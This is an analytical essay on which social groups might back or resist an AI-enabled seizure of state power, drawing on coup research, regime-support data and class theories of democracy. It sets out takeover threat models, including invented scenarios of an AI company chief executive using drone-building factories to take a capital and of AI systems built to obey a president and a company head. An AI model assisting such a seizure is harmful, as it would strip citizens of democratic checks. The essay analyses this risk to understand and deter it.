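# Which social groups would support or resist an AI-enabled seizure of power

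## What a seizure of power needs from other people

To seize power is to take control of a state illegitimately, whether suddenly or gradually. Leaders of past seizures needed soldiers who would follow orders, officials who would keep the ministries open, and a population that would go on working and paying taxes. AI researchers now ask whether advanced AI could do enough of this work to change whose cooperation is needed. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a state, so any claim about who would help or resist must be inferred from past takeovers, from surveys and experiments, or from arguments about what the technology will be able to do.

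### The forms a seizure can take

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines coups as illegal attempts by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In August 1953, for instance, a CIA-backed coup removed Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq.

In a self-coup, a sitting leader suspends or overrides the constitution. President Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support.

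Executive aggrandizement is slower. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) use the term for elected leaders who gradually centralize power and undercut the checks on it. Brookings's *Democratic Erosion* also includes interference with the civil service's independence. Often no single step looks like a seizure. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* lists Hugo Chávez's new health clinics in Venezuela among the popular measures that such leaders take while they weaken the checks on their office. Voters who welcome the clinics may pay less attention to the loss of those checks.

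Coups and changes steered by sitting rulers were the most common ways for regimes to end between 1789 and 2016, according to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which traced how more than 1,900 regimes ended. The paper defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine who leads and who stays leader, so it dates a new Iranian regime from 1953 although the Shah kept his throne. Since the Cold War, according to Bermeo, both classic coups and self-coups by elected leaders have become less frequent.

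An AI-enabled seizure is one that depends on advanced AI for force, administration, planning or persuasion. It may otherwise look like any of the forms above. The research group behind Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) has in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy, and stressed in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the day. Who leads the attempt gives three variants:

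- **Developer-led:** the head of an AI company leads. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios a government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and its chief executive responds by having automated factories build drones that take over the capital.
- **State-led:** people already in government lead. In another scenario a head of state brings all frontier AI development under one agency, uses it to win elections and watch opponents, and in the end dissolves the legislature.
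- **Joint:** the two act in alliance. A president might, say, give one company sole charge of the government's AI, and its chief executive might in return supply systems that obey the pair of them.

A president who tries to seize power starts with a chain of command, a civil service and usually a party. The chief executive of an AI developer has none of these. Bermeo's definition of a coup would exclude a developer-led seizure of power because a chief executive is not a state elite, but Forethought uses the word more loosely. A president who wants to rule without the legislature has to worry about generals and judges refusing to cooperate, while a chief executive has to worry about engineers long before any soldier is involved.

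### Wanting a takeover and being able to affect it

People can respond to a seizure in three broad ways. Active supporters do something the leader needs, such as making arrests, giving money or writing a legal opinion. Others acquiesce, neither helping nor opposing the seizure. Others resist, in ways that range from a clerk's quiet refusal to a general strike or armed revolt. Political scientists call it defection when the person who refuses is a soldier, police officer, official or ally of the ruler.

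Acquiescence is easy to mistake for support, and a ruler may not care about the difference. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Those plotters did not need most of the army to support them.

A group's preference, meaning the outcome it would like, is also distinct from its leverage, meaning whatever it can withhold that the ruler cannot do without. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) uses both to define a regime support group. The group's members must back the existing regime, and the regime's chance of losing power must rise substantially if they stop. The leverage can come from weapons, money, politically useful knowledge or the ability to bring large numbers of people into the streets.

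A regime can have many supporters but depend on relatively few of them. In two of the cases Knutsen and colleagues studied, most of the ruler's supporters could have changed their minds without much effect. In Rwanda in 1980, another research team estimated that President Habyarimana's supporters made up 62 per cent of the population. But when Knutsen and colleagues had country experts judge how many people the regime actually depended on, the resulting score was well below the world median for that year. The experts named party elites and military officers among those who mattered. In Uganda in 2000, the group that kept President Museveni's regime in power was also smaller than in the median country, though he won 69 per cent of the vote the next year.

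Knutsen and colleagues draw the same distinction among opposition groups, which can be mobilized or dormant. Members of a dormant group want the regime gone and could remove it in favourable conditions, but are doing nothing about it. To an observer, they look the same as people who have acquiesced, so it is hard to infer from a population's quiet whether it will resist or obey.

### Force, administration, and work

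Rulers have needed people for three things, and each gives a different part of the population some leverage.

Most obviously, a seizure of power needs armed force, and the soldiers who supply it can change sides or refuse to fire. Forethought argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a would-be plotter has few people to recruit.

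Day-to-day administration gets less attention, but a decree has no effect until officials carry it out. They have some discretion and can delay an order, interpret it narrowly, refuse it or tell a journalist about it. Officials' cooperation matters most for executive aggrandizement, which works through tax offices, licensing bodies, prosecutors and electoral commissions much more than through troops.

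Whoever seizes power also needs people to work and pay taxes. A general strike hurts a government because the state needs what the strikers produce. How much a state needs its workers varies, and did so long before AI. Governments that get their revenue from natural resources instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and often become less accountable to them, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

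Political scientists describe this dependence with two terms from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. In an electoral democracy, the selectorate is roughly the adult citizens, and the winning coalition is enough of them to win an election. Under a junta, both may be small groups of officers. Some writers on AI have used these terms to ask how small a winning coalition could become if machines did the work that rulers now need people to do.

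### Who has kept regimes in power since 1789

Researchers long had to guess at these coalitions from a country's institutions, for example by assuming that every one-party state had a broader base than every military regime. Knutsen, Dahlum, Rasmussen and Wig built the Regime Support and Opposition Groups dataset to measure them directly. It covers about 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries from 1789 to 2020 and relies on the judgement of about 1,000 country experts.

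The experts chose from fourteen social groups, which the codebook of V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project that ran the survey, lists as follows:

- the aristocracy, agrarian elites, business elites, the elites of the ruling party, and local elites such as chiefs;
- the state bureaucracy and the military;
- urban working classes (with their unions), urban middle classes, rural working classes, and rural middle classes such as family farmers;
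- ethnic or racial groups, and religious groups;
- a foreign government or colonial power.

The categories deliberately overlap, and the same group can be listed as both supporting and opposing the regime, as when army officers run a junta and naval officers plot against it. A group's score is the share of experts who name it as a supporter, so a group named by three of five experts scores 0.6. In most of their analysis, Knutsen and colleagues count any group scoring 0.5 or above as a supporter. To measure importance, experts named the single group that would most endanger the regime by withdrawing its support. To measure size, they estimated what share of adults belonged to the supporting groups combined, counting each person once, and chose one of five bands, from about 1 per cent or less to more than 30 per cent. A statistical model then converted the bands into a continuous score that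 allows for differences between experts.

Experts often disagreed. They all agreed that the military upheld the regime in Myanmar in 2002, but split evenly over Saudi Arabia in 1997. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real ambiguity about how much an army mattered, and some is noise. The broad trends are large enough to hold despite the disagreement.

| Group | Share of regimes relying on it, 1789 | During the 19th century | 2020 |
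|---|---|---|---|
| Aristocracy | about 75% | about 50% in 1848 | under 10% |
| Agrarian elites | about 50% | about 60% in the 1880s | under 10% |
| Urban middle classes | under 10% | about 35% in 1899 | about 40% |
| Urban working classes | under 10% | about 5 points above 1789 by 1899 | about 25% |

(About fifty African and Asian colonies entered the data in 1900, so comparisons across that year need some care.)

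Coalitions also grew, with the average size score rising from −1.1 in 1789 to 1.1 in 2020 on a scale from about −4 to 3, though there was almost no growth after 1990. The spread of democracy accounts for part of the rise, since the median democracy had five supporting groups and the median autocracy three. But autocratic coalitions broadened too. The Tsarist regime of 1900 relied on the aristocracy, agrarian elites, the bureaucracy and the military. By the 1960s the Soviet regime relied on party elites, urban and rural workers, the bureaucracy and the military, and had a much larger base. Some regimes still have narrow support (Eritrea's relied only on the military in 2020). But over two centuries rulers have mostly come to depend on more people, even where nobody could vote them out, so it would be a sharp reversal if AI let a handful of people govern alone.

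When scoring democracies, the experts counted the groups that uphold the elections themselves, not the government's voters. Many members of these groups may loathe whoever is in office. But someone who seizes power in a democracy attacks the system they support, which makes them natural candidates for resistance. Knutsen and colleagues identify the urban middle class as an important group of this kind in modern developed democracies. The fourteen categories are too coarse to show much more about AI, since an AI company's staff would presumably be counted among the urban middle classes and its owners among the business elites.

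### Whether broad support protects a regime

The same four researchers used the data in *Who Rules?* (2025) to test whether the coalition behind a regime affects how long it lasts. According to a summary of the results in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026), an otherwise average regime with a single supporting group has a predicted chance of about 10 per cent of breaking down in the following year. With ten or more groups, the chance is below 4 per cent, even after the researchers control for the number of supporters. If these yearly risks stayed constant, the first regime would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years, and the second at most about a third.

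Regimes also tend to last longer when more groups support them, and this holds among autocracies alone. Kiflemariam and Knutsen attribute this to different groups bringing different resources, which makes a single shock or defection less likely to bring the regime down. The causation could partly run the other way, since people have good reason to support a regime that already looks secure, so I would treat the size of the effect with some caution.

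A larger coalition appears to lower the risk that a regime breaks down through a popular uprising, but not through a military coup or self-coup. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Kiflemariam and Knutsen's own claim that a narrow coalition makes a regime more vulnerable to coups. By their estimates, broad support protects a regime better against outsiders than against insiders. A state-led seizure would come from insiders, so a democracy with millions of committed supporters cannot count on their number alone to deter one.

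A more basic limit is that these data record which groups sustain an existing regime, and those groups may not have helped create it. Business elites listed as supporters of a junta, for example, may have funded the coup, stayed out of it, or opposed it and then accepted the new rulers. The dataset is therefore good evidence of whom rulers have needed to stay in power, but much weaker evidence of who would help someone seize it.

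Researchers give five different answers to that harder question:

- On the economic view, people back or resist a takeover according to what they stand to gain or lose from it in wealth and income.
- Others hold that armed insiders settle the outcome among themselves while most people wait to see who wins.
- A third group points to partisanship, and argues that citizens will let their own side's leader take control when they would resist the same act by an opponent.
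- Some writers on AI think that sufficiently advanced systems would make supporters unnecessary, so that the preferences of most groups would stop mattering.
- Their critics reply that even a seizure with advanced AI would depend on many people, any of whom could refuse.

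## The view that economic interests decide who backs a takeover

The oldest explanation of who supports a seizure of power is that people who earn their living in the same way take the same side. Most writers who hold this economic view study how democracies arise and collapse, so their theories are about landlords, factory workers and taxpayers. These theories are relevant to an AI-enabled seizure because AI could change who earns what, and therefore who would gain from a takeover.

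### Landlords, workers and the people in between

In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), Barrington Moore argued that democracy could not coexist with powerful landlords who held their workers by force. These landlords needed a state that would enforce slavery, serfdom, debt bondage or vagrancy laws, and an elected government might not do so. They therefore allied with authoritarian rulers, and could block democracy where they were strong relative to the bourgeoisie, the owners of urban businesses. In *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (2004), Kurzman and Leahey quote Moore's best-known sentence, "No bourgeois, no democracy", and give the usual explanation that people who make long-term investments want predictable laws and limits on what the state can do to them.

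Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens gave workers more of the credit for democracy in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992). Industrial growth creates a business class and a working class together, so a strong business class tends to accompany democracy even where workers pushed hardest for it. Labourers scattered across estates find it hard to organize, and moving into cities and factories makes it much easier. In this account, the middle classes put their own political rights first and allied with whichever groups would help secure them.

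The three authors also broadened Moore's claim about landlords. They thought any landlord who depended on plentiful cheap labour had reason to fear democracy, whether or not he used coercion. Albertus (2017), in *Landowners and Democracy*, cites a review by James Mahoney, who found solid support for the broader claim but judged Moore's version falsified. In Chile and Uruguay, for instance, landlords who coerced their workers had contributed to democratization.

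### When a coup pays

A class can dislike democracy without its members being willing to risk overthrowing it. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) set out a way to calculate when its members would take that risk.

Their model has two groups, a small rich elite and a poor majority. In a democracy the deciding voter is poor, so the government taxes all incomes at one rate and shares out the proceeds equally, and the elite pays in more than it gets back. The elite can escape by mounting a coup, after which it sets the tax rate at zero. But the upheaval destroys some fraction of everyone's income. A coup is therefore worthwhile when that fraction is smaller than the fraction the elite loses through taxation. If collecting taxes wastes nothing, the condition is:

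share of income a coup destroys < tax rate × (1 − average income ÷ elite income)

Suppose average income is 100, each member of the elite earns 500, and the tax rate is 30 per cent. Each of them pays 150, gets back 30, and keeps 380. Democracy costs them 120, or 24 per cent of their income, so a coup pays if it destroys less than 24 per cent. (Acemoglu and Robinson also allow for waste in taxation. If it came to 5 per person, the elite would keep 375 and the threshold would be 25 per cent.)

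Now suppose the elite earns 900 and the tax rate is 60 per cent. Each member pays 540, gets back 60, and keeps 420. The threshold rises to about 53 per cent, so the elite would gain even from a coup that destroyed half the economy.

The majority could try to buy the elite off by promising lower taxes, but it faces a commitment problem because it can raise them again once the danger has passed. In the model, a promise holds only with some probability. If that probability is one half, even a promise to abolish the tax only halves the elite's expected loss, from 24 to 12 per cent of income in the example where the elite earns 500. No promise can then prevent a coup that would destroy less than 12 per cent of income. If a coup would destroy between 12 and 24 per cent, the majority can prevent it by promising a lower tax. At 18 per cent, it would have to promise to halve the tax to 15 per cent.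 If a coup would destroy more than 24 per cent, the majority can set whatever tax it likes.

Acemoglu and Robinson think some real democracies fall in that middle range. They cite research on El Salvador, where the parties representing most citizens tried to offer less redistribution in the 1990s for fear of provoking a coup. They also quote an account of Chile, where President Salvador Allende gave soldiers larger pay rises than civilians in equivalent grades, and the military overthrew him in 1973 anyway.

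*A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), an earlier version of the theory, deals with the timing of coups. A coup destroys less income in a recession because there is less to destroy, and the paper notes that the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 all came in hard economic times. In very unequal countries, the threat of a coup can return repeatedly. Argentina gave all men the vote in 1912, then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with democracy returning after each.

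Land reform should make coups less attractive in the long run, because a more equal society demands less redistribution. But landowners who expect reform have a reason to back a coup before it happens, and Acemoglu and Robinson partly attribute the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 to this.

### If AI moves income from labour to owners

If AI systems did much of the work that people are now paid for, more of a country's income might go to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres, and less to wages. The two examples above can illustrate this shift. An elite that makes up a tenth of the population receives half of all income when its members earn 500 each, and nine tenths when they earn 900.

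With the same even chance of a broken promise, a coup that destroyed 25 per cent of income would not be worth attempting when the elite earns 500. When the elite earns 900 and faces a 60 per cent tax, no promise could prevent it. That looks like a strong reason to expect AI to turn owners against democracy. But two things changed between the examples, and the tax rate did nearly all the work:

| Elite income | Tax rate | Elite keeps under democracy | A coup pays if it destroys less than |
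|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 380 | 24% |
| 900 | 30% | 660 | 27% |
| 900 | 60% | 420 | 53% |

If taxes stay at 30 per cent, making the elite almost twice as rich raises the threshold by less than three points. As long as taxation wastes nothing, the threshold can never exceed the tax rate, however rich the elite becomes. On this theory, owners made richer by AI would have little more reason to back a seizure unless they expected voters to tax away much of the gain. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voters will, because a person gains more from each extra point of tax the further their income falls below the average. Voters who had lost wages to AI might not get such taxes passed, though, and the outcome could differ a lot between countries.

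Ordinary citizens' stakes change even more. When the elite earns 500, an ordinary citizen earns about 56 and has about 69 after taxes and transfers. A takeover that ended redistribution would cost that citizen roughly a fifth of their income, before counting the damage from the takeover itself. When the elite earns 900 and the tax is 60 per cent, the citizen earns only 11, lives mostly on transfers, and would lose more than four fifths of their income. So the same shift that gives owners more reason to back a takeover also gives nearly everyone else a much stronger reason to resist it.

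In this version of the model, that reason makes no difference because citizens cannot act once a coup begins. In reality they might be able to, though people who no longer work would have less to withhold in a strike. AI could also lower the cost of a seizure, if part of that cost is the output lost when people stay home. But data centres and chip supplies might be vulnerable to sabotage or sanctions, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

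Several other assumptions carry the result:

- **The elite controls the army.** Acemoglu and Robinson take this as given, and call it a reasonable first pass. In a later paper, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2007), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, dropped it. A strong military may turn against the elite that relies on it, so the elite has to pay soldiers well and make policy concessions to them, and even that may not be enough.
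- **The elite acts as one.** In the 2000 version, a coup always succeeds if enough of the elite joins in, and nobody is tempted to let others take the risk. Actual investors could easily prefer to stay out of it and enjoy the lower taxes if somebody else succeeds.
- **The new ruler serves the elite.** After the coup, taxes fall to zero and property is safe. If the new ruler might confiscate that property instead, the sums look very different.

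### Fear of the ruler instead of the poor

Ansell and Samuels start from that last possibility in *Inequality and Democratisation*. Unlike theorists of redistribution, they think the wealthy fear the ruler much more than they fear the poor. A dictator can take a factory or a fortune without answering to a court, and people with new wealth and no political power have the most to lose from this, so they want democracy to restrain the ruler.

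Ansell and Samuels's model has three groups: a landed elite that rules, a bourgeoisie that owns most of industry, and the masses. Under autocracy, the landed elite takes a share of everyone else's income and spends nothing on public goods. If the elite refuses to share power, the bourgeoisie can rebel, and its chance of winning depends on how rich it is relative to the elite. Industrial growth gives the bourgeoisie more to protect and a better chance of winning. This growth also makes incomes less equal, so Ansell and Samuels expect autocracies with high income inequality to be more likely to democratize. Unequal landholding should have the opposite effect because it strengthens the landed elite.

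They compare two countries using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. China in 1880 had a Gini of 0.24, because nearly everyone was poor, and it did not democratize. Britain in 1867 had a Gini of 0.51, with a large and prosperous middle class, and was extending the vote. Two countries are weak evidence, but their statistical tests on two inequality datasets also link income inequality to democratization and unequal landholding to its absence.

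The earlier arithmetic can also include the risk of confiscation. Suppose a seizure destroys 10 per cent of income, and the new ruler may then take everything an owner has. An owner who earns 500 and keeps 380 under democracy would have 450 after a seizure if the ruler left the property alone. Even a 16 per cent risk of confiscation would make the owner better off on average under democracy. For an owner who earns 900 and keeps only 420 under democracy, the risk would have to reach about 48 per cent. Owners who pay moderate taxes therefore have good reason to fear a seizure, but very high taxes could make some owners willing to risk one.

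Whether business owners would support an AI-enabled takeover depends largely on who would rule afterwards. If a head of state seized power, the owners of AI companies would be much like the bourgeoisie in Ansell and Samuels's model, with valuable property that the ruler could take. If the chief executive of an AI company seized power, the company's other shareholders and the owners of every other business would face that risk, but the chief executive would not. Owners are therefore unlikely to form a single bloc, and the theory of redistribution only works if they do.

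### Testing the theories on landowners

Landowners should be the easiest case, since so many theorists agree about them. Albertus tested the claim directly across countries, which he says nobody had done before. He used agricultural censuses and population data from 1930 onwards to estimate the share of each country's families who worked on farmland they neither owned nor held as securely as owners do. The share averaged about 22 per cent and ranged from 0.1 per cent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73 per cent in Iraq in the early 1950s. A high share means that many people depend on landlords.

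Democracies with a high share of dependent farm workers were less likely to survive, even after Albertus controlled for income, economic growth, oil, urbanization and earlier changes of regime. Within the same country, a share ten points higher was associated with a score about five points lower on a 100-point scale of democracy. Class theories would predict both findings. But dictatorships with many dependent farm workers were no less likely to become democracies, and from around the 1970s the link between dependent farm labor and democracy began to turn positive in many countries.

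Albertus tested several explanations for landowners' shift towards democracy. One was that they had less to fear from voters because they could now sell to foreigners and hold their wealth abroad. Land reform by dictators and rural insurgency explained the shift better. Dictators in the developing world had been breaking up large estates, and landowners who saw this in neighbouring countries began to doubt that a dictator would protect them. Insurgencies also made repression expensive. Landowners who accepted democracy often seem to have done so on favourable terms, with constitutions inherited from the dictatorship and strong legal protection for property.

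These results support Ansell and Samuels's view more than Moore's. Landowners had the same kind of asset and wanted to protect it as much as before, but dictators had become the greater threat, so some landowners changed sides. If owners of AI companies reason the same way, we can't infer their loyalties from their wealth alone.

Albertus's data also fit poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. When he added income inequality to his analysis, it had no detectable relationship with either the arrival of democracy or its survival. Acemoglu and Robinson predict that democracy arrives most readily at middling levels of inequality, and they cite two papers from 2004 that tentatively support this. Historical cases also cast doubt on their prediction about coups. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the collapses of democracy between 1980 and 2000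 case by case and found that conflict between elites and masses over distribution drove fewer than a third of them.

### Workers, and the fear of workers

The evidence on workers fits the class theories better. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one. They then compared how often democracy followed each type of movement with how often it emerged where there was no organized mass opposition.

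Movements dominated by industrial workers did best at bringing democratic reform, and the finding held when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence on middle-class movements was mixed. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' own summary of the study, adds that movements led by peasants rarely brought democratic reform, perhaps because peasants lacked the power to force it or the motivation to introduce it. The summary contrasts Tunisia with Egypt after the Arab Spring. In Tunisia, organized labour was part of a broad coalition that helped bring about a peaceful transition. In Egypt, the movement drew mainly on urban professionals, and autocracy returned.

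Dahlum and colleagues argue that industrial workers have both wanted democracy and had the leverage to pursue it, through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. They found that the link between industrial workers and democracy was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades. But they studied campaigns against regimes already in power, and a group that can bring down a dictatorship will not necessarily mobilize to defend a democracy. Industrial workers, who had the best record in their data, also owe much of their strength to being employed. If AI left the economy needing few of them, they could still want democracy but have much weaker organizations.

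If workers threaten property, property owners may back whoever promises to stop them. Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo, Giacomo De Luca and Gianluca Russo tested this on interwar Italy in *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (2022). Towns with many Socialists differed from others in many ways, so simply comparing towns makes it hard to show that socialism caused fascism. To address this, the researchers used First World War casualties. Places that lost more soldiers voted more heavily for the Socialists in 1919, partly because the Socialists had opposed the war, and these places had looked much like the rest before the war.

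Where the Socialists gained votes for this reason, the Fascists later had more local branches, carried out more political violence and won a larger share of the vote in 1924. The extra votes came from other right-wing parties, not from the Socialists. Landowners' associations and local elites were also important to the Fascists' rise. Mussolini was already prime minister by 1924, and intimidation marred the election, so the vote is an imperfect measure of support. Still, this is about as close as the historical evidence comes to what Acemoglu and Robinson describe, with people who feared redistribution turning to a movement that would end democracy.

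Germany fits this view less neatly. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), by Gary King and three colleagues, estimates from local election results how different groups voted. The Depression hurt both the unemployed and people such as small shopkeepers, domestic servants and those who worked in family businesses. The unemployed were more inclined to turn to the Communists, while the others, who had become poorer but were unlikely to lose their jobs, swung more strongly to the Nazis. Economic interest can explain both choices, but a theory that divides people only into rich and poor cannot, since both groups were poor. Voting for the Nazis was also far from agreeing to everything Hitler did as chancellor.

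### Where class predicts badly

The middle class is the hardest group for these theories to account for. Moore's followers treat it as a natural supporter of democracy, Rueschemeyer and his co-authors call it ambivalent, and Dahlum and colleagues find mixed evidence. This matters because Knutsen and colleagues identify the urban middle class as one of the groups that uphold modern developed democracies.

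Whether the middle class backs a takeover may depend on what its members expect for their children. *Social Mobility, Middle Class, and Political Transitions* (Leventoğlu 2014) adds a middle class to Acemoglu and Robinson's model and assumes that neither a coup nor a revolution can succeed without its support. Middle-class parents who expect their children to stay comfortable may prefer the low taxes of an autocracy, while those who think their children may end up poor have reason to want democracy, which guarantees more redistribution later.

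By that logic, professionals who feared that AI would take their children's livelihoods should oppose a seizure. But Leventoğlu also reports that the Chilean middle class was more likely to support an authoritarian alternative in 1973, when it felt vulnerable under democracy, and to demand democracy in the 1980s, when it felt vulnerable under the dictatorship. Insecure people may turn against whichever regime they live under. If AI destroyed middle-class jobs in a democracy, the middle class might therefore become more likely to support a seizure, as in Chile in 1973.

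Another problem is that people with the same income and education may depend on different employers. In *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020), Bryn Rosenfeld studied Russia and other post-Soviet countries, where governments employ a large part of the middle class. State employees were less supportive of democracy than comparable people in private firms, and in Russia they were less likely to join the protests against electoral fraud in 2011 and 2012. A teacher or engineer on the government payroll has something to lose if the regime falls. By the same reasoning, if AI eliminated many private professional jobs and left more people dependent on the state for income, the middle class might become less willing to resist a takeover by the head of state. But Rosenfeld's evidence comes from established autocracies, and state employees in a democracy may be more loyal to the constitution than to whoever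 holds office.

Class does not easily explain which side educated people take. Kurzman and Leahey found that in six countries with pro-democracy revolutions between 1905 and 1912, including Russia, Iran, Portugal and China, people who called themselves intellectuals led the movements and did much of the organizing. In a later wave, from 1989 to 1996, countries where more adults had higher education democratized more, as did those with larger working and middle classes. But between the world wars, when intellectuals were demoralized and disorganized, more of them turned to anti-democratic movements. Their economic position does not obviously explain this change.

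Defenders of the economic view can reasonably answer much of this by saying that the labels are too broad, and that people do follow their interests once we know where their money comes from and who is likely to take it. Rosenfeld's state employees and Albertus's landowners both fit that description. But this defence risks making the theory too easy to rescue, since an analyst can usually find some economic fear to explain whichever side a group took. The Italian study is persuasive largely because the researchers could say in advance where support for the Fascists ought to be higher. A comparable forecast for an AI-enabled seizure would have to specify who would pay for redistribution, whose property the new ruler could take, and who would live on the ruler's money.

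Even a more detailed account of economic interests would leave out the military. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the military's objectives do not always match those of any one class and can affect whether a democracy survives. They name the military's role as a major area for future research.

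## The view that armed insiders decide and most people wait

Acemoglu and Robinson's rich elite can mount a coup because in their model it controls the army. Other political scientists think the important choices are made by people inside the army and at the top of government, who may not be acting for any class. On this view, landowners, workers and professionals can care a great deal about who rules but cannot affect a takeover in the hours when it succeeds or fails, so they wait to find out who won and then adjust.

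### Who has removed rulers

Part of the evidence for this view comes from how dictators have lost power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as soldiers or members of the dictator's own government, removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratize removed 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

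Bermeo's *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003) covers seventeen democracies that collapsed, in Europe between the world wars and in South America in the 1960s and 1970s, and three that survived similar trouble. She found that political and military elites, not ordinary citizens, ended most of the collapsed democracies. Voters' loyalties were surprisingly stable, though Germany, where millions moved to an extremist party, was an exception. Elites often mistook the strikes and demonstrations of a minority for a change in what most people wanted. Her finding doesn't make the public irrelevant, because the elites were still reacting to other people.

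Svolik's total also probably overstates how far insiders dominate now, because it includes the 1960s and 1970s, when coups peaked. Coups have since become rarer, and Djuve and colleagues report that in the decade before 2016, uprisings brought down regimes almost as often as they had around 1848 and in the 1920s.

### Why officers watch each other

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some coups succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He thinks a coup is closer to a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, than to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers may disagree about who should govern, but nearly all of them would rather be on the same side as the rest of the army than fight it.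 They also badly want to avoid the losing side, whose members can expect prison or worse.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose joining a successful coup is worth +2 to an officer, joining a failed one is worth −6, and standing aside is worth 0. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the expected value of joining is

2*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.75. An even chance is nowhere near enough, since joining would then be worth −2.

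Suppose each officer's estimate of *p* is the share of the corps he expects to join. If everyone in a corps of 100 expects half of it to join, nobody joins, and the coup fails even if all 100 wanted it to succeed. If everyone expects 90 to join, all 100 do. The officers have the same opinions of the coup in both cases and differ only in what they expect each other to do.

Officers' preferences still affect how likely success must seem before they join. An officer who likes the plotters' cause enough to value success at +4 will join if the chance of success seems above 60 per cent, while one who values it at only +1 needs about 86 per cent. But a believable report that the army has already changed sides could persuade both of them to join.

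These payoffs may also explain why so many people do nothing. Suppose an officer who openly resists a coup gets +2 if it fails and −6 if it succeeds. He will resist only if he thinks the coup has less than a 25 per cent chance of success. If he thinks the chance is between 25 and 75 per cent, his best choice is to wait.

Waiting helps whoever already holds the government buildings and command posts. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's report, makes this point in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, where he explains how a tenth of an army could prevail over the rest. Most of the other soldiers may prefer the old government, but none can be sure that the others do, and asking is dangerous. Once the army appears to have accepted the new rulers, everyone outside it has good reason to work with them too.

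This would explain why plotters have so often tried to capture radio stations, since a broadcast lets every officer know what the others have just heard. Australian Outlook gives Singh's phrase for creating this impression of inevitability, "making a fact". It would also explain why many coups involve little bloodshed. Officers told Singh they were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, so a side that believes it has lost tends to give up.

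### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne keep a running list of coup attempts since 1950, and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list contained 491 attempts up to 2024, according to *coups and regimes*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis. Of these, 245 succeeded, about half. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and said substantial revisions to the data would follow within weeks.

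The attempts are very unevenly spread. Bolivia had 23, of which 11 succeeded. Venezuela had 13, and every one of them failed.

A coup's chance of success depends a great deal on who leads it. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by whether the officers in charge already belonged to the political elite. Attempts led by these insiders succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those led by outsiders. Rank alone did not determine which group an officer belonged to. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954, but the paper counts the first as an outsiders' coup and the second as an insiders' coup because by 1954 he sat on the ruling junta.

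Singh's theory accounts for this gap quite well, because a general who claims to speak for the army is easier to believe than a captain who does. But generals also command more troops and may be better placed to choose when to act, so someone who thought that force decides everything would expect much the same gap.

In dictatorships, outsiders' coups roughly doubled the likelihood of a transition to democracy around the time of the coup, while insiders' coups had no significant effect. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that officers outside the elite have more in common with ordinary citizens and are more likely to disrupt the existing coalition. Insiders' coups, which have the best chance of succeeding, are therefore the least likely to bring new social groups into power.

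### Spain in 1981 and Moscow in 1991

Individual coups can show more directly than success rates can how beliefs affect what people do. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led armed Civil Guards into the Spanish parliament and held its members hostage, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters claimed to have King Juan Carlos's backing, and several regional commanders hesitated.

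The king spent the evening telephoning commanders to say he opposed the coup. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and told the whole country the same. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered around midday. Without winning any battle, the king had made it very hard for any officer to believe that the rest of the army would join. Some officers may instead have obeyed him out of personal loyalty, and the outcome would have looked much the same.

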